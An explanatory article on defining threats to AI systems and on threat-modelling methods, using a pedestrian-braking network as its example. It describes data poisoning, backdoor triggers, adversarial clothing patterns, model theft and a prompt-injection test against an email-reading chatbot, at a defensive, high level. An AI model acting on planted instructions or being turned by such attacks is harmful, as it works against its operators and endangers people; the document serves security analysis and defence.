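# Threats to AI systems, and how identifying them differs from hazard analysis

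## What the word threat means, and the terms around it

In computer security, a threat is something that could cause trouble for a system, such as a theft of its data or a flood in the server room. Standards bodies define the word so that engineers in different companies can compare the threats they list. One definition for artificial intelligence is in entry 3.39 of ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020, a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident", which may harm systems, organisations or individuals. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

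Safety engineers, who work on things like cars and medical devices, look for hazards rather than threats. The same technical report defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The words threat and hazard differ mostly in the terms that surround them, since a potential cause and a potential source sound almost interchangeable. That similarity makes it easy to confuse threat identification (listing what could cause an unwanted incident to a system) with hazard analysis (finding how a system could cause harm, and under what conditions).

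One example of an AI system is a driver-assistance function that brakes for pedestrians. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network marks any pedestrian in each frame. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of hand-written rules. If someone is in the car's path and the driver does not react, the software sends a braking command. The carmaker trained the network on a large set of images in which human annotators had drawn a box around each person. The weights that resulted from training are stored in a model file, and every car of that type has a copy. The pedestrian and the people in the car can get hurt, and so can the people in the car behind, because the function can also brake when nobody is in the way.

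### The definition, word by word

"Potential" means that a threat exists before anything has happened. An engineer can list "someone tampers with the training images" as a threat on the first day of the project, and the entry stays valid even if nobody ever tries it.

The word "cause" means that a threat comes before the damage. The tampering is therefore a threat, but the network's resulting failure to detect a pedestrian is not, although in ordinary speech people might call the car a threat to pedestrians.

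The definition places an "unwanted incident" between the cause and the harm. That term has no entry of its own, so its meaning has to come from the phrase itself, as an event that somebody with a stake in the system did not want, even if an attacker did. An incident need not hurt anyone. If the network fails to mark a man who is standing safely on the pavement, the failure is an incident, but he is unharmed. The definition therefore contains two separate uncertainties, whether the cause will produce the incident and whether the incident will produce harm.

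The entry covers harm to systems, organisations and individuals. A corrupted model file is harm to a system, a recall that costs the carmaker a year's profit is harm to an organisation, and the pedestrian is an individual. Clause 8.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text quotes an older definition from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary standard for information security, which covers only harm "to a system or organization". Under that wording, an analyst can account for harm to the pedestrian only indirectly, through what the collision costs the carmaker. Entry 3.39 cites no source, while the entry for vulnerability cites ISO/IEC 27000, so the drafters seem to have added individuals themselves.

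The current version of the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2012, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could adversely affect an organisation's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation through an information system. The effect must come by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. This definition covers more kinds of victim than either ISO wording, but fewer ways of causing harm. NIST's online glossary lists both this definition and the short ISO-style one on the same page.

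### Asset, vulnerability and risk

An asset is anything that has value to a stakeholder. This definition comes from an earlier security standard, with "the organization" changed to "a stakeholder". The same widening brought individuals into the definition of threat. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, or be affected by it, so a person crossing the road in front of the car is one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists assets specific to AI, including the data for training and testing, the trained system, its input data during operation, the computing resources and the people with the skills to run it all. In the braking example, these are the annotated images, the model file, the camera frames, the training computers, and the annotators and engineers. The list also includes less tangible assets: reputation, time, skills and personal autonomy.

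A vulnerability is a weakness, in an asset or in a safeguard, that one or more threats can exploit. If the carmaker trains on whatever images its supplier delivers and nobody checks a sample, the missing check is a vulnerability. Without a threat to exploit it, the missing check does no harm, and the carmaker may not notice it for years. NIST also looks for vulnerabilities outside the software, for instance in supply chains, in poorly defined business processes and in departments that do not talk to each other. It uses a separate term, predisposing condition, for circumstances that make harm more or less likely once a threat event has begun. Its examples include a computer with no network connection and a flood-prone site.

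Risk is the loosest of these terms. The ISO documents define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to include good effects. NIST treats risk as typically a function of how bad the effects would be and how likely they are, and safety engineers likewise combine the probability of harm with its severity. For the braking function, security and safety engineers usually both want to weigh a possible harm by its likelihood and severity, but they disagree more about how to estimate the likelihood.

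### Two chains

Security engineers string their terms together like this:

threat source → threat → vulnerability → incident → harm

A threat source is the person, group, event or condition from which a threat comes. The threat exploits a vulnerability, leading to an incident that may cause harm. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on managing information security risks* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022) describes nearly all of this sequence in a note to its definition of risk: threats exploit vulnerabilities of information assets and thereby harm an organisation.

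The arrows simplify two things. A vulnerability is a condition that already exists when the threat occurs, not an event that follows it. A single pass through the chain is also rare. According to NIST, risks generally materialise through a series of threat events, each of which takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities, and an attacker can exploit some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others. NIST calls such a series a threat scenario. ISO/IEC use a similar term, risk scenario, for the sequence or combination of events that leads from the first cause to the unwanted consequence.

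The safety engineer's chain is shorter:

hazard → hazardous situation → harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. A car that fails to brake for pedestrians is a hazard even in an empty car park, and a hazardous situation arises when somebody steps in front of it.

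Both chains end in the same word, and the word does not mean the same thing in both.

### A definition of harm that came from safety

TR 24028 uses the word "harm" in its entry for threat and cross-references entry 3.17. That entry, taken from Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

Suppose a competitor copies the model file out of a car. The original still works, nobody is hurt, and no property is damaged unless the commercial value of a secret counts as property. Or suppose leaked camera footage shows a pedestrian leaving a clinic. She has lost some privacy, but her health is unaffected. Neither outcome obviously meets the definition of harm, so neither cause obviously meets the definition of a threat. Yet the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists model stealing among the security threats specific to AI and gives a whole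 clause to privacy threats. Clause 7.2 also mentions "intangible harm" to social and cultural environments, which the text's own definition of harm leaves out.

The mismatch is probably a drafting error rather than a deliberate position. Other cross-references in the same glossary are also wrong. In the entry for vulnerability, "control" comes from ISO/IEC 27000, where it means a safeguard, but the cross-reference points to a definition from a standard on electrical drive systems, where it means purposeful action on a process. The cross-reference for "threats" in that entry is off by one and points to "system". In the entry for risk, an effect can create "opportunities and threats", so a threat there is a bad result of uncertainty, the counterpart of an opportunity. But the cross-reference points to entry 3.39, which defines a threat as a cause. ISO/IEC cut the phrase about opportunities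 and threats from their copy of the definition of risk when they revised ISO/IEC 27005 in 2022.

In the definition of a threat, harm is best read broadly, as loss or damage to something a stakeholder values. NIST uses this broad sense and counts damage to an organisation's mission, functions, image or reputation. Safety engineers keep the narrow sense because their methods exist to prevent injuries, and including a lost trade secret would distract from that work. The difference causes trouble when a security team and a safety team fill in the same table and each writes "severe harm".

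### Threats without an attacker

Entry 3.39 doesn't mention intent, so a potential cause can be a burglar or a power cut. This breadth is intentional and long-standing in the standards. BSI's *Information technology. Security techniques. Information security risk management* (2008), the British version of an early, since superseded edition of ISO/IEC 27005, covered both deliberate and accidental threats, including those from a system's physical surroundings. TalTech's *Exaples of threats* [sic], a university handout based on that family of standards, lists threats ranging from theft and eavesdropping to dust, corrosion and volcanic phenomena.

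NIST sorts threat sources into four kinds. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers and data. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, caused by ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what the designers expected. NIST explicitly includes sensors in this category. Environmental sources are disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation does not control.

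NIST's categories of threat source don't divide quite as one might expect. Bombing is listed with earthquakes under environmental sources, as a man-made disaster, although it is presumably deliberate. The organisation's own power supply is structural, while the public grid is environmental. NIST rates adversarial sources on capability, intent and targeting, each on a scale from very low to very high. It rates the other sources only on their range of effects, since something like a flood has no intent to rate.

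ISO/IEC make a similar division with fewer categories. In their 2022 text, risk sources can be human, environmental or technical, and according to a note, human sources can be intentional or unintentional. Splitting the human category this way gives four kinds again. The pairing below is approximate because the two bodies define their categories in different terms.

| Kind of source in NIST | Nearest kind in ISO/IEC 27005 | An example from the braking function |
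|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Human, intentional | A competitor copies the model file |
| Accidental | Human, unintentional | An annotator forgets to draw boxes around small children |
| Structural | Technical | The camera's image sensor degrades with age |
| Environmental | Environmental | A flood destroys the only store of training images |

One practical reason to keep all four is that different sources often produce incidents that look the same. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be due to a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Users would see the same outage in each case, but an engineer who listed only attacks would miss the last three causes.

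One sort of failure fits none of the four kinds well. The network may miss a pedestrian at dusk with every component working, no attacker, and no identifiable mistake. This fits the structural category poorly, because nothing has aged or run out, and dusk is hardly outside the expected conditions. NIST wrote the categories in 2012 for information systems in general, where equipment mostly either works or fails, but a trained network can work as built and still be wrong some of the time.

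### The narrower use in AI security

People who work on machine learning security usually use "threat" more narrowly, to mean an attack on a model. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Those criteria don't cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a worn-out sensor.

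One document can use "threat" in both the wide and the narrow sense within a few paragraphs. In clause 8.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some threats arise without an attacker, because people misunderstand what an AI system can do and use it for the wrong job. The specialised security threats to machine learning in clause 8.2 all involve an attacker. They are data poisoning (altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves), adversarial attacks (altering an input so that a finished model gives a wrong output, which security researchers also call evasion) and model stealing. The same clause gives software bugs as an example of a common security threat, although by the glossary's definitions a bug is a weakness and therefore a vulnerability.

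*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines the term specifically for AI. The first half of the definition is the familiar "potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or an organisation", which again omits harm to individuals. The second half comes from an earlier ETSI method for analysing threats, in which a threat consists of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset.

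ETSI's definition of a threat is useful because it forces the analyst to write a full sentence. For example, "an employee of the annotation supplier deletes boxes from the training images" is a threat in ETSI's sense, but "poisoning" alone is not. ETSI then places the threat in a tree of threat types, where data poisoning is a kind of information corruption, which is a branch of manipulation. AI can be the target of a threat or the agent behind one.

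This definition of a threat is hard to apply when there is no agent. Even a loose reading that counts a flood as an agent would not cover a gap in the data. Yet ETSI itself lists incomplete data under information loss, in a passage about forms of attack, and adds that the route of attack may be quite different from that in other systems. A training set can be incomplete because somebody removed images, but far more often it is probably because nobody took them.

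Other fields use the word for things as different as a person and a system state. In an International Atomic Energy Agency definition listed on a page hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, a threat is a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act, so the threat is the burglar rather than the burglary. *Threat (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, gives a 2011 definition of a threat as a state of the system or its environment that can lead to adverse effects. A safety engineer who saw this definition without its heading would think it defined a hazard.

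The definition the carmaker chooses determines what goes on its list of threats. A team that uses the narrow sense will list the copied model file and the deleted boxes but leave out the forgetful annotator and the ageing sensor. That does no harm if another team is looking for those problems. If no other team is, the wide definition is the safer one to start from.

### Five terms and one collision

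An employee of the annotation supplier could delete the boxes around people pushing bicycles in the training images. A network trained on those images would tend to treat such people as background. The possible deletion is the threat, and the employee is its source. The vulnerability is that the carmaker accepts the images without having a second annotator check any of them.

Suppose the employee does it, and the carmaker installs the resulting model file in its cars. From then on, the cars do not reliably brake for people pushing bicycles. This is the hazard, and it exists even on roads where no bicycle ever appears. (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method, defines the word more strictly.) A woman then wheels her bicycle across the road in front of one of these cars, the network does not detect her, and no braking command goes out. The missed detection is the incident,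 and her position in front of the car is the hazardous situation. The car hits her and breaks her leg, which is the harm in both the narrow and the wide sense.

Here the hazard arose before the incident, so the two chains interleave rather than meeting only at the end. A security engineer might object that the incident took place months earlier, when the doctored images entered the training set and the carmaker lost control of its own data. The objection is fair, and TR 24028 cannot settle it because it does not define an incident. A team that uses both chains has to agree on when the incident occurred.

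If the source is instead a tired annotator who skips the same boxes by mistake, the vulnerability, the hazard, the incident and the broken leg stay the same, and only the narrow use of "threat" stops applying. If a competitor copies the model file, the security chain is complete, from the source through an unencrypted file to a loss for the carmaker. There is no safety chain, because a copied file does not by itself make any car brake worse. The reverse case is low sun that blinds the camera, which belongs in any hazard analysis of the function but which an engineer who lists only attacks will miss. Under entry 3.39 it is also a threat, though whether that makes threats a kind of hazard is disputed.

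## How threats to an AI system are identified

Security engineers list threats as one step of threat modelling, in which they describe a system, list the threats to it, rank them and choose a response to each. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) repeats a four-question version from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is any good.

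Threat identification is older than modern machine learning, and most of the process applies to AI systems unchanged. The main difference is how an attacker can change what the system does. With hand-written software, the attacker has to change the program or find a mistake in it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training images, so anyone who can change the images can change the behaviour without touching the code, and an engineer who reviews only the code will find nothing wrong.

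### Scope and diagram

A team first decides what the analysis covers. For the braking function, that could be the car alone, or the car together with the carmaker's training computers and suppliers. If the analysis covers only the car, the list of threats will leave out the employee who deletes boxes from the training images, because that employee acts only outside the car. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) advise including the collection of training data in the system diagram, even if someone else trained the model. They also ask the team to name one key asset and its most important property at the start, such as customer data and its confidentiality. For the braking function, these would probably be the network's detections and their correctness.

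The usual picture of the system is a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the one under analysis), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. A simplified diagram of the braking function has one line for development and one for the road:

annotation supplier → image store → training → model file → update server → car

street → camera → neural network → braking software → brakes

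The lines meet in the car, where the network runs with the weights from the model file.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass between parts that it trusts to different degrees. One lies between the supplier and the image store, and another between the update server and the car. A third, between the street and the camera, is unusual because the team cannot limit who provides input, whereas a bank can require users of its website to log in. The braking function is meant to react to strangers, so anyone can step in front of the camera wearing or carrying anything.

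When a team leaves an element out of the system diagram, it misses every threat to that element. For example, a team that doesn't draw the update server won't consider who could impersonate it. However, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Mbaka and colleagues, who found that written descriptions of the system and of the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

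### Assets and attackers

The next step is to list the assets. The carmaker's list would start with the annotated images, the model file and the camera frames. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, used the research literature to list a pedestrian detector's assets and sorted them into data, models and algorithms. They say the sorting led them to identify an algorithm that matches image features to words, which they thought a team might otherwise overlook.

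The team writes down each attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and access to it. For example, a competitor of the carmaker wants the model file, needs little prior knowledge, and gets access by buying a car. The employee of the annotation supplier wants the cars to fail and can edit the boxes, but has never seen the weights. A prankster who wants cars to brake for no reason has access to the street and knows nothing about the network.

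One of these threats can make another easier to carry out. If the competitor's copy of the model file ends up on the internet, the prankster can study the network and test patterns on it at home before trying them on a road. A team that rates each threat separately can miss this connection.

A tired annotator who forgets to draw bounding boxes has access but no goal. A team that uses the wide definition of a threat can still list this annotator as a threat and leave the goal blank.

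### Enumerating by checklist

The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft. Its six letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it took place), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Each is the loss of a property the system should have. The team considers which of the six could happen at each element in the diagram or, in a variant of the method, at each interaction between elements.

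The table applies STRIDE to three assets of the braking function, with the lost property in brackets.

| STRIDE category | Annotated images | Model file | Camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (authentication) | An outsider delivers images in the supplier's name | A fake update server sends the car a file | A device on the cable poses as the camera |
| Tampering (integrity) | An employee deletes boxes around people pushing bicycles | An intruder alters the weights before release | An intruder alters frames on their way to the network |
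| Repudiation (non-repudiation) | No log shows who deleted a box | No log shows who approved a release | Nobody can prove what the camera filmed before a crash |
| Information disclosure (confidentiality) | Pictures of recognisable people leak | A competitor copies the file | Footage of a woman leaving a clinic leaks |
| Denial of service (availability) | Malware locks the image store | A damaged file stops the network from starting | A bright lamp blinds the camera |
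| Elevation of privilege (authorisation) | An annotator's account can also release models | A doctored file runs commands on the car's computer | Malformed frames exploit a bug and take over the computer |

Most of these entries would appear in a threat model of any connected product. Only the deleted boxes and the altered weights depend much on the function having learned from examples.

Some threats do not clearly belong in any one row. Suppose a pattern printed on a jacket stops the network from marking the wearer. The camera works and its image of the street is accurate, so nobody has tampered with data in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues classify such inputs as spoofing of the image source, but another analyst might reasonably choose tampering. The choice matters little as long as someone identifies the threat. It is harder to classify a network's failure to detect a pedestrian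 at dusk when every part is working, because none of the six properties has been lost.

Beyer objects that STRIDE is largely about people who act without permission, and that it leaves out those who cause harm within their permissions. The supplier's employee could do the latter, because they are allowed to edit boxes. Deleting boxes fits the tampering row well enough, but a team that pictures an intruder for every cell of the table may not think of it.

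Zhang and colleagues have published a full STRIDE matrix for their detector. Unlike the carmaker's system, theirs uses a ready-made model trained on pictures and text to label the training images. There are therefore no human annotators to bribe, but whoever supplies the model can hide something in it. The system diagram has 16 elements: two external entities, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. With six threat types, that gives 96 cells, each with a likelihood rating and a colour for severity.

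Six of the 96 cells have a high likelihood, and 48 have a low one. Five of the six high ratings are for spoofing and tampering at both the source of the raw images and the data flow that brings them in, and for denial of service on that flow. Since outsiders supply the images, this is a sensible place for a carmaker to look first. The sixth high rating is for denial of service at the last process, where the finished detector runs.

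The rest of the matrix is less informative. Five of the seven data flows have the same ratings as one another in every column, as do the three data stores, which suggests that the team rated kinds of element more than individual ones. The matrix is also inconsistent with the accompanying text. Zhang and colleagues write that the finished detector faces a high risk from inputs made to evade it, but its ratings in the matrix are low for spoofing and medium for tampering. They rate the disclosure of street images as low partly because it hardly affects how the system functions, while conceding that it could affect pedestrians' privacy. A team that judged severity by the effect on pedestrians might rate it differently.

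### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Two unrelated adaptations of the checklist have the same name. The older one is by Mauri and Damiani (2021). As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe it, the analyst takes the assets from each stage of a model's life, from data collection through training to deployment, and works out how each could fail. The analyst then identifies the threat from the security property that the failure would violate. For the carmaker, one asset would be the set of boxes. If the boxes around some group of people are missing, the lost property is integrity and the threat is tampering. Starting from failures helps here because the analyst can describe the missing boxes before deciding whether anybody removed them on purpose. Von der Assen and colleagues object that the analyst has to do all the mapping by hand, and that the evaluation covered only one use case and involved no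 users.

The newer method is by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, who do not cite the older one. They keep the six letters and give each a new meaning for AI:

| STRIDE category | Meaning in the 2026 method |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model service to collect what users type |
| Tampering | Poisoning the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Losing the record of where an output came from |
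| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing power with costly inputs |
| Elevation of privilege | Talking a model out of its safety rules |

These meanings suit chatbots, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they optimised the framework for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The framework fits the pedestrian detector badly. A detector has no safety rules that anyone could bypass through conversation, so the last row is empty. The mapping also omits the patterned jacket, although Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a software tool that tests for evasion. A carmaker who replaced the old meanings with the new ones would also miss ordinary threats such as the fake update server.

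They tried the method on one chatbot in a test environment. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified the emails as a likely route for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they cleaned up the retrieved documents and marked them off from the chatbot's own instructions, 15% succeeded. This is decent evidence for the two fixes but weak evidence for the checklist, because nobody analysed the same chatbot without it, and prompt injection through emails was already well known.

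### Enumerating by known attack

A team can also start from attacks that others have described. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that sorts techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains how engineers use it. The team takes one attack and, for each step, looks for a weakness in its own product that would let somebody carry out that step. If every step is possible, the team adds the attack to the list.

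For the patterned jacket, the steps might be to buy a car, copy the model file from it, use the copy to work out a pattern, print the pattern on a jacket and wear it in traffic. If the model file is encrypted, the team has to check whether an attacker could work out the pattern without a copy. The team can rule out the attack only if the attacker can't complete one of the steps and has no way around it.

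OWASP, the source of the four questions, has its own catalogue, the *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page guide that a community of contributors keeps up to date. It groups attacks by where and how they take place rather than by their result. In OWASP's example, model theft by breaking into a live system and reading the weights is one entry, and theft of the weights from a data scientist's version store is another. The slides of *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), a talk at an OWASP conference, list three groups: threats through use, threats during development and threats to the running application. This grouping would probably suit a carmaker, where different departments look after the training computers and the cars.

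On 14 October 2026, ISO/IEC added to these catalogues by publishing ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats specific to AI systems. It covers these threats throughout a system's life, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them, and is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI. In its summary, ISO (2026) mentions training data and models among the things to protect and data poisoning among the threats. ISO says the standard complements the general security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. A carmaker, for example, still needs those to secure its servers.

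OWASP claims that its AI Exchange shaped ISO/IEC 27090. This is plausible because Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, was also working on the standard, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. Because of this overlap, an entry found in both is not confirmed by two independent groups of experts.

Catalogues save a team from having to invent attacks, and they include some that an engineer without a background in machine learning would be unlikely to think of. But they cannot include attacks that nobody has described yet. Beyer also objects that ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer networks, records how known attackers behave against systems already in use. The same objection seems to apply to ATLAS. A team still has to examine its own system to find out what that system must protect.

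von der Assen and colleagues automated part of the search with a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws the system from a library of 72 labelled shapes, most of which stand for AI assets such as training data or a model. The software reads the labels and looks up matching threats in ATLAS, the AI Exchange and a catalogue by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The user then goes through the suggestions and keeps those that apply.

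### Enumerating by asset

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel find the attack-by-attack approach too slow because a team has to go through its whole product again whenever somebody publishes a new attack. They propose examining the product once, recording what an attacker could do to each asset, and comparing every new attack with that record.

They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about the outputs (such as a confidence score), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for the data, the model and its training). Validation results are easy to forget, but a test report showing that the network often misses people in dark coats would save an attacker a lot of work.

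For each asset, the team records which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Security engineers traditionally think in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Intel method gets its nine capabilities by splitting confidentiality and integrity into four each and leaving availability undivided.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example from the braking function |
|---|---|---|
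| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A competitor copies the model file |
| Partially inspect | Read a part of it | An annotator sees one batch of images |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its effects | A rival works out from test drives which coats the network misses |
| Monitor | See whether and how often someone uses it | A supplier sees how often the carmaker fetches images |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part | An intruder controls the image store |
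| Make limited changes | Change a part, or change it under constraints | An employee deletes boxes but has to avoid notice |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | The deleted boxes alter the weights |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | An outsider uploads street photographs that the carmaker collects |
| Withhold | Prevent access | Malware locks the image store |

The stronger capabilities include weaker ones, so the team needs to record only the strongest capability that each weakness gives an attacker. For example, someone who can change the whole image store can also read it.

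Two rules are then used to derive capabilities over one asset from capabilities over another. Under one rule, an attacker with a capability over part of an asset also has a capability, usually a weaker one, over the whole. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two sources, one of which an attacker controls. The attacker can make only limited changes to that source, because manual inspection would catch obvious ones, and has no access to the other. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the combined dataset.

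The other rule is that an attacker who controls one asset can only influence the assets that depend on it. Attackers who can change the training data at will can influence the model but cannot set its weights, because the training algorithm computes them from the data. An employee who deletes boxes decides what the network is trained to treat as background, but does not choose and cannot predict the millions of weights that result. Similarly, the person in the patterned jacket controls part of the input frame but can only influence the network's output.

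A weaker capability gives the attacker less control, but it does not necessarily cause less damage. Contributing is near the bottom of the ranking, yet Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". Their main example is a backdoor attack, in which poisoned training data teach a model to react wrongly to a chosen pattern. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the inputs later, so that the pattern appears. If a carmaker trains a model on photographs from the public, anybody can contribute poisoned ones and later place the pattern on a street where the cars' cameras will capture it.

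The comparison is simple enough for software to do. Each attack in the collection has a list of the minimum capabilities it needs, and the program checks whether the team's record includes all of them. If one is missing, the attack is out of scope, and the record shows why. When a new attack comes out, somebody adds its requirements to the collection, and the old analysis of the product remains usable.

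The approach also lets the team document its assumptions about parts it did not make. The carmaker cannot inspect the supplier's offices, but it can record which capabilities an attacker might have had over the images before delivery, and its reasons for assuming so. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept a documented history or the producer's reputation as a reason. Reputation is rather weak evidence, because a well-known supplier can also have a dishonest employee.

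So far the evidence for the method consists of worked examples, including a company's document-search system and a coding assistant. In both, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mostly use the old terms "read" and "write" rather than their finer scale, which raises some doubt about whether busy engineers would distinguish nine capabilities. The rule about indirect influence is useful even to teams that don't adopt the scale, because it shows why restricting access to the model file does not protect the model.

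### Ranking threats and recording responses

Enumeration produces more threats than anyone can deal with, so analysts commonly rank them by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use scales from 1 to 5 and call a product of 20 or more critical. They give a higher likelihood score to attacks that need little skill and for which tools already exist. Their chatbot scored 4 × 5 = 20 before the fixes and 2 × 5 = 10 afterwards. They concede that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that two analysts may disagree. Microsoft's DREAD, a rating scheme that accompanied STRIDE, fell out of use because it was too subjective.

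A team can use its goals to shorten the list of threats before scoring them. von der Assen and colleagues did this with a legal advisory firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The tool ThreatFinderAI found ten assets in the firm's diagram. The firm chose confidentiality as its main concern, which reduced the ten assets to four. For the most important of these, customer information, the tool suggested six threats. Three did not apply because they concerned model development, for which the firm did not use customer data. The firm already knew about a fourth, theft from the customer database. The remaining two were personal data leaking through the prompts and sensitive material appearing in the letters.

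The tool can also estimate the cost of the remaining risk. Users give best-case and worst-case estimates for the cost of an incident and the number of incidents, and the software draws 100,000 random combinations. For lost customers, the worst-case estimates were five incidents in ten years at 500,000 Swiss francs each, or 2.5 million francs in total. The simulation's pessimistic result, its 80th percentile, was about 2.67 million francs. The upper estimates were not meant as absolute limits, but an 80th-percentile result should hardly exceed their product, so rankings based on such simulations need as much scrutiny as those made in a meeting.

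The team records a response to every threat that remains, usually a safeguard. For the bicycle boxes, a second annotator could check a sample of each delivery. A safeguard does not have to be in the component that has the weakness. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that the makers of a self-driving car could counter a backdoor in the vision model by comparing its output with a laser scanner's, which may be cheaper than retraining. Other responses change who bears the loss. The legal firm considered insurance, and von der Assen and colleagues suggested letting its customers choose between a cheaper letter drafted with the model's help and a more expensive one from a human expert.

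A usable record for the boxes would describe each threat in a full sentence and list the asset, the attacker's access, the rating, the response and the person responsible for that response. It should also include the threats that the team rejected, with reasons. If the carmaker changes its annotation supplier, the team can then check which rejections depended on the old one.

### How well threat modelling works

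Nobody has a complete list of the threats to any real system, so researchers can't directly measure how many a method misses. Instead, they compare its output with a list made by experts or with a published catalogue, or they ask users what they think of the method.

The older evidence on STRIDE is mixed. Scandariato and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that STRIDE was relatively time-consuming, despite its reputation as a light method, and that analysts tended to overlook threats. The study covered ordinary software, but there is no obvious reason to expect analysts to overlook fewer threats in an AI system, where they must also consider the training data.

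von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on a planned platform for medical data. Four experts in security and data science first found 44 threats by hand. Seven other people then analysed the same platform with the tool after watching a video tutorial. None of them claimed any knowledge of security. In the experts' judgement, four of the seven found all the relevant threats. Two of the four were data scientists, one had a degree in software systems, and one was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets.

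The pharmacist's result is less surprising than it looks, because the tool's collection of 96 threats includes everything on the experts' list. Participants had to recognise relevant threats among suggestions, which is much easier than thinking of them. Rejecting suggestions that do not apply is harder, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to do this and that the tool needs better filters. The test supports the modest claim that a good catalogue lets non-specialists produce a first draft.

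Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published a more demanding comparison in July 2026. They found 337 papers in a search of the research literature, of which eight described suitable methods. They applied three of these methods to a system at a small company that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, and the researchers concentrated on four processes that use a language model.

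The researchers assessed three methods against OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. One was ThreatFinderAI. Another, the AI-as-a-Service framework by Gülen and colleagues, lists STRIDE threats for groups of AI assets. The third, ADMIn by Kumar and colleagues, starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The table lists the parts of the system where each method found threats of the kinds on OWASP's list.

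| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
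| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

Nine threat categories applied to the system. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of them, the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three, and five appeared in none of the analyses. The methods were best at identifying attacks that arrive through the data or queries to the model. They identified no supply-chain threats, although the company buys its language model as a service, and no threats from excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe.

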